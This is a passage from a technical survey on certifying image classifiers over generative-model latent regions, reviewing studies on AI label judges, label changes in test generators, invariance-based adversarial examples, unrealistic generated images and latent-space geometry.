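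Broader tasks give worse results. For the task of listing everything in an image, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, put the quality of the models' labels at about 50% to 80% of human performance. When Volkov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it was right on 77.6% of images by the new labels, while EVA-02, a conventional classifier, scored 91.4%. If GPT-5.4 had been used to check EVA-02, it would have been wrong more often than EVA-02 was. Newer models may well do better.

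Part of the difficulty is the number of options. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested an older model, GPT-4o, on images with one correct label. The model was right on about 80% when choosing from all 1,000 classes and on 92% when choosing from four that are easy to confuse. A judge for a latent region could answer an even narrower question, such as "Is this still a 6?", as long as "no label" is one of the options.

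A model that often mislabels images can still help catch people's labeling mistakes. Kisel and colleagues had people look again at difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators, without telling them where each suggested label came from. In about half of the cases, they adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together label images better than either does alone.

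### Whether the judge shares the network's mistakes

For a certificate, the judge's accuracy on the images that f gets wrong matters more than its overall agreement with people. As with a specification network, any mistake that the judge shares with f goes undetected.

Ollikka and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They chose some unusual poses that the classifier EfficientNet recognised and others that it got wrong, then tested people and other models on both groups. People did about equally well on the two. The accuracy of five other image classifiers fell from 80.0% on the poses EfficientNet recognised to 54.2% on those it got wrong, so they shared many of its weaknesses. Among the multimodal models, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4o and 32 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by less than 5 for two versions of Gemini 1.5. The wide spread among these 2024 models suggests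 that one has to test each judge against each network.

The ImageNet results also suggest that GPT-5.4 depends less than EVA-02 on mistakes in the original labels. On images with a single correct label that differed from ImageNet's original one, GPT-5.4 was right 46.1% of the time and EVA-02 35.6%. EVA-02 had trained on ImageNet's labels and probably learned some of their mistakes.

Independence is easy to overestimate, though. Volkov and colleagues paired GPT-5.4 with SigLIP2-g, an image-and-text model that is right on 89.0% of images, because their error patterns were uncorrelated. When the two models agreed, they were still wrong 4.7% of the time. If their errors were independent, this figure would be roughly 3.4% even if they always picked the same class when both were wrong, and much lower if they picked wrong classes at random from a thousand. Some images are probably hard for both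 models, and some of the new labels may be wrong.

Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. The three judges in *GenOlympiad* agreed with each other on more than 96% of questions. If each differs from the human majority on 4.7% of questions, as the main procedure did, independent errors would produce only about 91% agreement. Two judges must then both differ from the majority on at least 2.7% of questions, compared with 0.2% under independence. On some of these questions, the human majority may have been wrong.

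A standard formula converts this kind of overlap into a number of independent judges. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten language models, which makes them worth about 3.5 judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) the correlation was 0.39 on a text task, and nine models were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so no number of judges with a correlation of 0.39 would be worth more than 2.6. The figures for images may differ.

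The kind of mistake a judge makes also matters. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked a set of labels and unanimously accepted 58% of the valid ones and 26% of the invalid ones. A judge that tends to approve whatever it is shown can look excellent on a latent region where few labels change. If 2% of the images have a new label and the judge keeps the original label every time, it agrees with people on 98% of the images but catches none of the changes. The useful figure is the share of changed labels that the judge catches.

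*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports a similar bias when one model grades another. The judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The paper proposes calibrating each pair of judge and model against known correct answers. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. For a latent region, people would have to label those examples, and many should come from near the region's limits, where f and the judge are both most likely to miss a change of label.

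## How often labels change inside latent regions

If labels almost never changed inside latent regions, it would hardly matter whether a person, a model or nobody checked them. The best evidence on how often they change comes from software testing, where researchers build test generators that alter an image until a classifier's prediction changes. Several of these tools alter the image in a generative model's latent space. Like invariance specifications, they rely on the assumption that the altered image keeps its original label, and a few studies have checked that assumption by asking people what the images show.

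### Five test generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators on handwritten digits from MNIST, photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet. Every digit and house number started as a 5, and every ImageNet picture started as a pizza. Each tool produced 100 digits, 100 house numbers and 20 ImageNet pictures, except that one tool couldn't handle ImageNet.

Two of the tools use a generator. Sinvad adds random numbers to an image's latent vector. Feature Perturbations gives a generator a target class and then alters the output of the generator's early layers. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly, and DeepJanus bends the curves in a vector drawing of the digit.

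The researchers recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site and showed each image to two of them. For digits and house numbers, the choices were the ten digits and "not a digit". For ImageNet, the choices were pizza, the classifier's answer, some other object, and no real object. They dropped an image if the two people disagreed about whether it was valid. They also ran two automated validators, programs that check whether an image resembles the training data.

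In the table, "valid" is the share of the remaining images that people judged valid, and "kept" is the share of those valid images that still had their original label.

| Tool | What it changes | Digits: valid / kept | House numbers: valid / kept | ImageNet: valid / kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinvad | Latent vector | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Generator's early layers | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
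| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| DeepJanus | Vector drawing | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not tested |

Sinvad's house numbers often stayed valid but lost their label, which was 5. Both automated validators passed all 100 images. The two assessors agreed about the validity of 74 and judged 67 of those valid, but only about 6 of the 67 still showed a 5. Most of the others were good images of a different digit, such as a 1. Even if all 26 disputed images had been clear 5s, only about a third of the 100 would have kept their label. The validators could not detect the change because a 1 resembles the training data as well as a 5 does.

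Sinvad's 9% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people read unaltered house numbers correctly. The photographs are small and blurry, and some include part of a neighbouring digit, so people might misread some of them even unaltered. DLFuzz makes only slight pixel changes, which rarely turn one digit into another, yet only half of its valid house numbers kept their label. Without a figure for unaltered photographs, 50% is a fairer comparison for Sinvad than 100%.

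The results for digits are easier to interpret because people read digits reliably. The two tools that work inside a generator preserved 58% and 54% of digit labels, while the other three preserved at least 92%.

On ImageNet, Sinvad's main problem was validity. The assessors agreed on only 10 of its 20 pictures and judged 6 of them valid, of which 5 were still pizzas. Feature Perturbations kept the label on all 20 of its pictures, but with so few pictures the true rate of label changes could still be as high as about 14%. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Feature Perturbations did better because, unlike Sinvad, it keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training.

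### What a changed answer selects for

The tools kept an image only if the classifier no longer classified it as a 5, and a good classifier makes that change when the image stops being a 5. The selection therefore favours images whose label has changed, so the 91% figure does not mean that 91% of the images near a typical house number show a different digit.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a share q of the images in a region have a new label, and that f makes a mistake on a share e of images. A tool draws images at random and keeps those on which f departs from the original answer. If the label is unchanged, the tool keeps the image only when f is wrong. If the label has changed, the tool keeps the image unless f mistakenly sticks to the old answer, which we can also assume happens at rate e. Among the images it keeps, the share that still have their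 original label is

(1 − q)e / ((1 − q)e + q(1 − e)).

Suppose q is 5%. If f is wrong on 5% of images, half of the images that the tool keeps have their original label. If f is wrong on only 0.5%, that share falls to about 9%, and with a perfect f it would be zero, although the region is the same. A share of 9% can therefore come from a region where only one image in twenty has a new label. We can't calculate q from the real figures, because the tools search for images that change f's answer instead of drawing images at random.

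The published rates are more useful for interpreting counterexamples, because a verifier also selects images on which f departs from the specified answer. When a verifier finds a counterexample in a region of house numbers, an engineer has good reason to suspect an error in the specified label before one in f.

A certificate depends on whether the label changes anywhere in the region, which can happen even if 99.9% of the region's images keep their label.

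### Why classifiers and people get confused together

Kang, Feldt and Yoo, who built Sinvad, expected its images to be ambiguous and count this as a strength. In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024), they argue that a search through all possible pixels can fool a classifier with meaningless noise. A search limited to realistic images mostly cannot do this. If the classifier is good, the search can confuse it only by finding an image that really does lie between two classes.

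They tested this on digits and handwritten letters. For each of 100 starting images in each collection, Sinvad looked for the closest latent vector at which the classifier's answer changed. Two standard pixel attacks started from the same image and aimed for the boundary between the same two classes. People then rated from 1 to 5 how much each result looked like the original class and how much it looked like the other one. The confusion score was

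5 − |rating for the other class − rating for the original class|,

so an image that looked equally like both classes scored 5.

Sinvad's image was the most confusing of the set for 55% of the digits and 58% of the letters. Each set also included the unaltered image, which was sometimes the most confusing because a few real digits are hard to read. The two ratings added up to about the same total for Sinvad's images as for real ones, so Sinvad's images weren't simply bad pictures. People took 7.2 seconds on average over Sinvad's digits, compared with 6.1 for real ones.

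Kang and colleagues didn't measure how often the label changed, but their result helps explain the rates Riccio and Tonella found. In a good latent space, f's output tends to change near where people's labels change. This is useful for a tester who wants difficult images, but for someone with an invariance specification, it means that a more realistic generator won't remove the class changes and may make them a larger share of the counterexamples.

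They tried 1,000 times to move from each digit to each other digit, and the success rate varied widely between pairs. They point out that it is easier to draw a 4 that looks like a 9 than a 3 that looks like a 4. This suggests checking a region around a 4 more closely in the direction of 9s.

Sometimes encoding and decoding an image changes its label before any search begins. Kang and colleagues passed an unusual 7 through several autoencoders with very small latent spaces, and it came back as a 3, a 4 or a 9, depending on the autoencoder. A latent region centred on such an encoding has the wrong label at its centre. The problem can be widespread when the generator is too simple for the data. On shrunken ImageNet photographs from ten classes, a classifier was right on 67.4% of the originals, 59.5% after a large autoencoder had rebuilt them, and 32.6% after a simple one had. Blur probably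 explains some of that loss, but an engineer can easily check the centres for changed labels, because each region has only one.

### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

Riccio and Tonella compared tools that differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much depends on the generator. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used one search method with three kinds of generator. The autoencoders received no label. The GANs, which are trained against a second network that detects generated images, received the class as an input. The diffusion model received a written prompt that named the class.

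The researchers created 100 starting images for each generator and task, and kept those that the classifier got right. The search then added random noise to the latent vector, combined the most promising results and repeated this up to 250 times, stopping at the first image that changed the classifier's answer. The noise started at either a ten-thousandth or a thousandth of the latent space's range, and doubled whenever the search made no progress. The search also clamped every latent vector to the range seen in training, a precaution that Sinvad lacked in the earlier study. The researchers recruited 364 people and again showed each image to two of them.

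Each entry below gives the number of images on which the classifier changed its answer, then the number that people agreed were valid, then the number of valid images that kept their label.

| Task | Starting step | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Small | 4 / 2 / 2 (100%) | 8 / 6 / 5 (83%) | 44 / 20 / 6 (30%) |
| Digits | Large | 99 / 73 / 36 (49%) | 96 / 67 / 42 (63%) | 87 / 35 / 12 (34%) |
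| House numbers | Small | 33 / 17 / 7 (41%) | 36 / 11 / 5 (45%) | 66 / 26 / 15 (58%) |
| House numbers | Large | 66 / 26 / 8 (31%) | 83 / 30 / 15 (50%) | 95 / 22 / 4 (18%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 32 / 17 / 5 (29%) | 46 / 21 / 4 (19%) | 78 / 47 / 29 (62%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 39 / 12 / 4 (33%) | 69 / 22 / 5 (23%) | 87 / 54 / 37 (69%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | Small | 14 / 11 / 9 (82%) | 85 / 63 / 23 (37%) | 86 / 79 / 39 (49%) |
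| ImageNet, teddy bear | Large | 14 / 14 / 9 (64%) | 85 / 71 / 23 (32%) | 87 / 82 / 46 (56%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | Small | 25 / 23 / 21 (91%) | 87 / 77 / 36 (47%) | 71 / 70 / 65 (93%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | Large | 25 / 20 / 15 (75%) | 99 / 86 / 44 (51%) | 73 / 73 / 63 (86%) |

The classifiers changed their answer on 1,819 images. People agreed that 1,177 of these were valid, and 634 of the valid ones (54%) kept their label. So only about a third of the apparent failures were clearly mistakes by the classifiers.

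Giving a generator the class did not reliably preserve the label. The GANs received the class, yet only 44% of their valid images kept it, compared with 54% for autoencoders that received no label. On CIFAR-10, the GANs kept 9 of 43 labels. The diffusion model did better, at 62%, and kept the label on most of its pizza images. Maryam and colleagues made it follow the prompt less closely during the search than when it generated the starting images, so a different setting might improve its results further.

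The search selected these images because the classifier's answer had changed. The digit classifier was right on 99.5% of its training images, and 51% of the valid digits kept their label. The house-number classifier scored 95.2%, and only 41% of its images kept theirs. These results don't neatly fit selection as the whole explanation, since the most accurate classifier should then have the smallest share of labels kept. The generators and the difficulty of reading the images differ too much between tasks to isolate the effect.

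Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps change labels more often. Pooled over all tasks, 55% of valid images kept their label with the small step and 53% with the large one. This is weak evidence that the size of a latent region doesn't matter, because the search could double its step many times, so a small first step didn't keep it near the starting image. The search also stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed, so both versions sampled images near the classifier's boundary, however far that was from the starting image.

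The counts also give a rough estimate of how many starting images had a class change nearby, which is more relevant to a certificate. For each generator and task, the search produced at most one image from each starting image. With the large step, 324 of the 1,108 starting images (29%) led to a valid image that had not kept its label. With the small step, 219 (20%) did. The two assessors may have disagreed about the class of a few of these images. On the other hand, the search stopped after its first success, so it would have missed any class change farther along. The main uncertainty is distance. The results include the size of the first step but not how far each search went, so an engineer can't convert the 29% into a rate for a box of a particular size.

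### Keeping the search close to the start

If the distance matters, a limit on it should help. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the method behind Feature Perturbations, which does set such a limit. The generator has n layers, and the method adds an adjustment to each layer's output. If p stands for all of the adjustments together, the limit is

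‖p‖ < ε.

Their formal definition requires a limit under which the label never changes, but in practice they accept one under which it sometimes does. They report that people judged about 80% of the altered images in their earlier experiments to have kept their label, and they note that a tighter limit would raise this figure.

Testing can be useful even if only 80% of the altered images keep their original label. Dunn and colleagues deliberately trained one network to tell palaces from castles by the weather, calling a building a palace if the sky was clear. When they altered pictures of palaces until this network answered "castle", the sky visibly clouded over in 67% of them. Someone who looks through a hundred such pictures will spot the fault even if twenty of the buildings have turned into something else. But 80% is not enough for a certificate, which requires the network to give the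 original answer on those twenty as well.

The 80% figure comes from images that had fooled a classifier, so typical images within the same limit may well do better. But Riccio and Tonella found much lower rates with the same method on digits and house numbers, which suggests the figure probably depends on the generator and the task.

Truncation also keeps generated images close to familiar ones, by pulling latent vectors towards their average. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) tested different strengths of truncation. A setting of 1 means no truncation, and lower values pull the vectors closer to the average. On digits, human assessors accepted 11 of 25 test images (44%) without truncation and 80% at a setting of 0.6. The best settings were 0.6 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for pictures of clothing. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only two assessors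 and a few dozen images, but an improvement of that size is worth having. Truncation makes the images less varied, however, so a certificate for the smaller region would cover fewer unusual digits.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) compared three newer tools on ten ImageNet classes. Twenty people said whether the original object was still present.

| Tool | How it changes the image | Object still present |
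|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | Adjusts a control network attached to a diffusion model, with a penalty for changing pixels | 79% |
| GIFTbench | Mixes diffusion latents and adds noise | 46% |
| Mimicry | Mixes in latent vectors from another class | 29% |

Mimicry's low figure is expected, because it deliberately moves towards another class. Regions built as a line between two encoded images may have the same problem. HyNeA did best, but it changes the weights of a network instead of moving a latent vector, so its result is little evidence about latent regions, except that a penalty for visible change seems to help. GIFTbench covered only pizzas and teddy bears, and agreement between the assessors was modest, so the gap between the tools is more reliable than the individual rates.

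### Certifying across a class change

All of these studies looked at images on which the classifier changed its answer. A certificate rules out such images, so the danger is an image whose label has changed when the classifier's answer has not. Tramèr and colleagues looked for images of this second kind by changing pixels in MNIST digits. Other researchers had already trained networks with proofs for these pixel changes.

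One of those networks came with a proof that it would classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly after any change of up to 0.4 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumed that no such change could alter a digit's correct label.

To test the assumption, the researchers wrote a program that compared a digit with slightly rotated, shifted or resized training images of other digits. It picked a close match and moved the original's pixels towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A digit's label counted as changed only if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new digit.

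| Permitted change | Made by | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.4 | Hand | 88% |
| A few pixels by any amount (about 25 on average) | Program | 55% |

All the participants gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

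On the program's images with changes of up to 0.4, the certified network gave the original label 96% of the time, so it was as stable as the proof guaranteed. But it agreed with people on only 60% of these images according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. On the images made by hand, agreement fell to 12%, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

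These agreement rates follow almost directly from the table. A network that never changes its answer is wrong whenever the label changes. If 37% of labels change, it can agree with people on 63% of images, and if 88% change, it can agree on 12%. The proof is mathematically correct, and the errors come from the specification.

The 70% rule makes the table conservative, since a digit whose label people are split on doesn't count as changed. Under the same limit of 0.4, the program changed 37% of labels and the person changed 88%, so a class change probably existed in most regions where the program failed to find one. Similarly, an automated search that finds few class changes in a latent region is weak evidence that few exist.

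The labelling is also hard to automate. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, used the same program to make training images and concluded that its labels were not correct. They had ten people relabel 500 of the images. Retraining an ordinary digit classifier with the program's labels cut its accuracy on normal digits from 99.9% to 7.9%, while retraining with the human labels cut it only to 95.0%. The larger drop may partly reflect the retraining method, since a network already hardened against pixel attacks still reached 92.0% with the program's labels and 99.0% with the human ones. Rauter and colleagues don't report how many labels were wrong. Their finding doesn't affect the rates in the table, which rest on human labels, but it means that nobody can count class changes with the program alone.

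### From pixel regions to latent regions

The pixel study's reasoning applies fully to latent regions, but its percentages don't, because pixel regions and latent regions have different shapes.

Class changes can be extremely rare within a pixel region and still occur in nearly every such region. Random noise as large as the change that turned Tramèr and colleagues' goldfinch into a pineapple leaves the bird easy to recognise. Almost all points in such a region keep the label, so a random sample would probably miss the exceptions. A latent region has far fewer dimensions, and many of them change something visible, so any class change it contains is likely to take up a larger share of the region and be easier to find by inspecting samples. This expectation is reasonable, but these studies did not test it, since none of them drew images from a latent region that a verifier had certified and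 asked people to label them.

The size of the region also matters. The test generators could move far from the starting image, but some certified regions are tiny, such as those in which Hanspal and Lomuscio varied every latent dimension at once. Class changes are probably much rarer in such small regions than in the test generators' results. A segment between two different photographs can be far longer, so the published rates are more relevant there.

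Because of a selection effect, a certificate for an accurate network is also some evidence that the label stays the same within the region. An accurate network changes its answer when the label changes, so a verifier will not certify it on most regions that contain a class change. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20% of regions contain a class change, and that the verifier certifies an accurate network on 5% of those regions and 90% of the others. Then only 1.4% of the certified regions contain a class change.

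That protection weakens if f has learned to ignore real changes. If the verifier also certified f on 60% of the regions with a class change, about 14% of the certified regions would contain one. Training a network to pass verification can have this effect. Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on digits whose label had changed under the 0.4 limit. An ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while one designed to withstand pixel changes agreed 8% of the time. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. A classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or white is very stable, because that step removes most small changes. But the paper shows a 1 and a 4 that become the same image after that step, so the classifier must give both the same answer.

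Tramèr and colleagues reduced the problem, without eliminating it, by also training on slightly rotated and shifted digits. Training f on images from the latent regions that the verifier will later check carries a similar risk. If the correct label has changed for some of those images but the training data still uses the old one, f learns to repeat the specification's mistakes, and its certificates no longer help to reveal them.

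## Whether unrealistic images weaken a proof

Even if every label in a latent region is correct, some of the images may be ones that no camera would produce, such as a 6 whose loop breaks up into grey squares. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* treats such images as a minor problem, because successful verification still shows that the network is robust on a large class of images, and if verification fails, someone can inspect the counterexample to work out whether the classifier or the generator was at fault. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) regard a network's behaviour away from its data as undefined, so they consider a fault found there a false report that wastes the time of whoever investigates it.

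Unrealistic images do not weaken a complete certificate, because a proof about every image in the region still covers the realistic ones. But many verification runs end without one, and then the unrealistic images can cause problems. If one of them blocks the certificate, the engineer may respond by retraining f on images like it. Training methods that aim for certificates also concentrate on the worst case in a region, which may well be an unrealistic image, since f has never been trained on anything like it. The effort then goes into improving f on unrealistic images, and the engineer has to check its behaviour on real images again afterwards.

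Partial results can mislead even more. Suppose a verifier cuts B into 1,000 cells and certifies 950 of them. If the realistic images occupy only 40 cells, all 40 could be among the 50 that failed.

### Why generators draw in-between images

A better generator won't always solve the problem. If the real images fall into separate groups, any continuous generator that covers more than one group must also produce images that belong to none. This is because latent regions such as boxes, balls and line segments are connected (all in one piece), and a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) made this argument about GANs, and Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues used it in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020) to calculate how many such images there must be.

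To see why it holds, suppose that every real image in one group is at least a distance D from every real image in another, and that B contains a latent vector for an image in each group. Along the straight line from the first vector to the second, the generated image's distance from the first group starts at 0, ends at D or more and changes continuously, so at some point it equals D/2. The image at that point is also at least D/2 from the second group, because the groups are at least D apart, so it belongs to neither group.

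Photographs of faces with and without glasses are a plausible example. A latent axis that adds glasses has to pass through intermediate images, perhaps with half-transparent frames, unless the generator slides the glasses in from outside the picture.

Tanielian and colleagues assume that the latent vectors follow a normal distribution, that the generator produces two groups of images equally often, and that an image changes by at most L per unit of latent distance. If the gap between the groups has width D, crossing it takes a latent distance of at least D/L. If D/L is 0.1, their bound implies that at least about 4% of the generated images lie in the gap. For a fixed L, the largest possible share of realistic images falls towards zero as the number of groups grows, provided the generator still covers them.

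A generator can reduce that share of bad images by crossing the gap very quickly or by leaving out some groups. Neither helps a certificate much, because a fast crossing is still part of the region and leaving out a group creates a gap in coverage. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data (2020)* proves that a continuous generator, however it was trained, has a positive probability of producing images outside a disconnected dataset. A probability of one in a billion would hardly matter to someone sampling images, but a verifier still has to cover the part of the region that produces them.

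Such images occur in practice. Tanielian and colleagues sorted generated images by how fast the image changed with z. The fastest-changing digits included some that resembled both a 0 and a 6, and the fastest-changing pictures of clothing included shoes with unrealistic shapes. Discarding the fastest-changing 20% of digits raised precision, an automated estimate of the share of realistic images, from 91.2% to 93.3%. An engineer could similarly drop the parts of a region where the image changes fastest, although a fast change can be realistic.

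The argument doesn't apply when a region stays within one group. For example, a head can turn from left to right through poses that are all real. Giving the generator a class label also helps, because each class has fewer separate groups than the whole collection. However, Tanielian and colleagues still found spurious images in varied classes such as "bubble". The gap between two digits is also an assumption. Tanielian and colleagues consider it likely for symbols designed to be easy to tell apart, but some handwriting falls between a 4 and a 9.

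### The shape of a 100-dimensional latent space

The usual way of drawing a latent region adds unrealistic images for a different reason. Many generators are trained on latent vectors whose coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With 100 coordinates, the squared length of a vector is the sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so lengths cluster near √100 = 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

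Now take the box in which every coordinate lies between −2 and 2. This looks generous, since a single coordinate falls in that range about 95.45% of the time. But all 100 have to fall in it at once, which happens with probability

0.9545¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01.

The box leaves out about 99% of the vectors that the generator would normally receive. It also includes places that the generator almost never encountered in training:

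| Place in the latent space | Length of the vector |
|---|---|
| Centre of the box | 0 |
| Halfway between two typical vectors | about 7 |
| Typical vector | about 10 |
| Random point in the box | about 11.5 |
| Corner of the box | 20 |

Only about 1.5% of training vectors are longer than 11.5, so most of the box's volume is unusual, and its corners are far more so. The certificate has to hold at all 2¹⁰⁰ corners.

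A larger box captures more of the probability but has more distant corners. In 100 dimensions, a box that holds 99% of the probability must let each coordinate range over about ±3.9, which puts its corners about 39 from the origin. A ball centred on the origin avoids the corners, but it needs a radius of about 10 to hold half of the probability. A ball of radius 5 holds only about one part in 10¹⁵, while a box of ±5 holds about 99.99%. Toledo and colleagues state that a radius of 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but that figure is right for one latent dimension, not 100.

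Straight segments have a similar problem. Two typical vectors drawn independently are nearly perpendicular, so their midpoint has a length of about 7, and fewer than one training vector in 50,000 is that short. A small box around one typical vector is much safer. If each coordinate can move by 0.1, no vector in the box is more than 1 away from the starting point, so if the starting vector has length 10, every vector in the box has a length between 9 and 11.

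An unusual latent vector length doesn't prove that the image is unrealistic. Truncation, which pulls latent vectors towards their average, often improves images. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, people accepted 13 of 25 CIFAR-10 test images without truncation and 17 of 25 with truncation set to 0.6. However, that generator applies truncation in an intermediate latent space, whose geometry differs from that of the normal distribution. The geometry shows where the generator has had little training, but someone still has to inspect the images it produces there.

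### Filtering by reconstruction error

One remedy is to detect unrealistic images automatically. Riccio and Tonella study two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, which both use an autoencoder trained on the same data as the classifier. The autoencoder should reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a validator rejects any image whose reconstruction differs too much from the original.

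The two differ mainly in how they set the threshold. DAIV's autoencoder returns a mean and a variance for each pixel, and its users choose the threshold that best separates the training data from a second collection chosen to be unlike it. For digits, they used pictures of clothing. SelfOracle instead fits a gamma distribution to the errors on the training data alone, and the user picks how often it may reject a normal image. Riccio and Tonella allowed one false alarm in 10,000.

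Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people on 78% of images, which they call a good match. But most of the images were valid, so a validator can score well by accepting nearly everything. On ImageNet, both validators accepted all 70 images on which the human assessors agreed, including the six that people had judged invalid. Riccio and Tonella explain that an autoencoder trained on such varied photographs learns enough low-level features to rebuild almost anything, including an incoherent patchwork.

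Across all three collections, people judged 95 images invalid. DAIV rejected 40 of them and SelfOracle 29. Most of DAIV's correct rejections and all of SelfOracle's were house numbers made by DeepJanus, which draws them in black and white. The two validators also rejected all 46 of these house numbers that people could read. On digits, neither validator rejected any of the 19 invalid images. DAIV also rejected 138 valid digits, many because the background wasn't completely black.

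*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems (2025)* describes a validator that combines several image measures, chooses which examples people should label, and clearly outperforms reconstruction error alone. But any validator will make some mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes depends on where the engineer uses the validator.

If the validator only sorts counterexamples after a failed proof, a mistake costs some time or misleads the debugging. If it becomes part of the specification, the requirement changes to

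if the validator accepts G(z), then f(G(z)) = y.

Every valid image that the validator rejects drops out of the certificate without warning, so those 46 readable house numbers would have had no guarantee. The argument that a successful proof still stands applies only when the verified set contains all the realistic images, and a filter can remove some of them. It is therefore safer to try the proof on the whole region first and add a filter only if the proof fails.

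### Restricting the proof to a model of the data

Toledo and colleagues instead start from properties that should hold for every possible input. Most of those inputs are noise, so they use a generator to confine the search to something like real data. Their method, DFV, trains an autoencoder, places its decoder in front of f and searches a box of latent vectors. For a clothing classifier, one property required f to rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it classified an image as "sneaker". Checking this property doesn't require labeled images.

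They ran four tools that only search for counterexamples and three verifiers on 20 such properties. To measure realism, they passed each counterexample through a larger autoencoder 100 times and averaged the structural similarity between the copies and the original. The median score was below 0.1 without the decoder and above 0.6 with it. The counterexamples found without the decoder mostly looked like noise, while many of those found with it resembled boots, trousers or sandals.

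The improvement is obvious from the pictures, but the score probably overstates it. The counterexamples tended to score higher than the median photograph in the real test set. A small decoder produces smooth, simple pictures that another autoencoder can easily reconstruct, so a high score partly reflects a lack of detail.

The restriction also let one verifier, nnenum, produce 25 proofs, counting repeated runs, where it had produced none over all inputs. But the decoder had only two latent dimensions and 24 hidden neurons, because the verifiers couldn't handle much more. The box of ±3 contained over 99% of the probability, so its corners were hardly a concern. It is unclear how much of the variety in real clothing two numbers can describe, and Toledo and colleagues say that further work must establish whether the model represents the data faithfully.

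For a network that steers a drone from 200-by-200-pixel images, they used larger generators and gave up on verifiers altogether. One search tool, PGD, was run five times on each of ten properties:

| Where PGD searched | Violations found | Properties violated |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 50 | 10 |
| Images from an autoencoder | 28 | 6 |
| Images from a GAN | 9 | 2 |

Toledo and colleagues interpret a counterexample that disappears under DFV as probably irrelevant. That will often be right, since the unrestricted counterexamples looked like noise. But a generator that can't produce a certain kind of road will also exclude failures on that road, and the difference between 28 and 9 shows how much the result depends on the choice of generator. Larger latent spaces also brought back some strange images, such as a sandal that seemed to be printed on a shirt.

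*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) addresses the problem of choosing the box. It uses a flow, a generator that can be run backwards, so every image has exactly one latent vector. A flow also gives each image a likelihood, which is higher the better the image fits the learned distribution. This flow stretches or shrinks volume by the same factor everywhere, so the most likely images come from the latent vectors with the highest density, which form a simple shape around the centre. An engineer can calculate exactly how large that shape must be to contain, say, the most likely 90% of images, in any number of dimensions. With a suitable latent distribution, the engineer can describe the shape to a verifier using linear constraints.

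Abu Zaid and colleagues checked the trained flows. For real images of the digit 0, the lengths of the latent vectors matched the intended distribution well, but their directions did not, and only about half of the 784 dimensions passed a test of symmetry. They conclude that the region contains the real data it should, but probably also foreign images.

The proof covered only a small box containing less than 1% of the planned region, because the verification tool behaved erratically with several networks joined together. The run took 3.7 seconds, about as long as 160 to 170 separate proofs around individual images. In *VeriFlow (2024)*, a longer version of the paper, two verifiers also finished their tasks within seconds. These are useful results about speed, but they don't yet show that a verifier can certify a network on the most likely 90% of images.

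### Foreign images with a high likelihood

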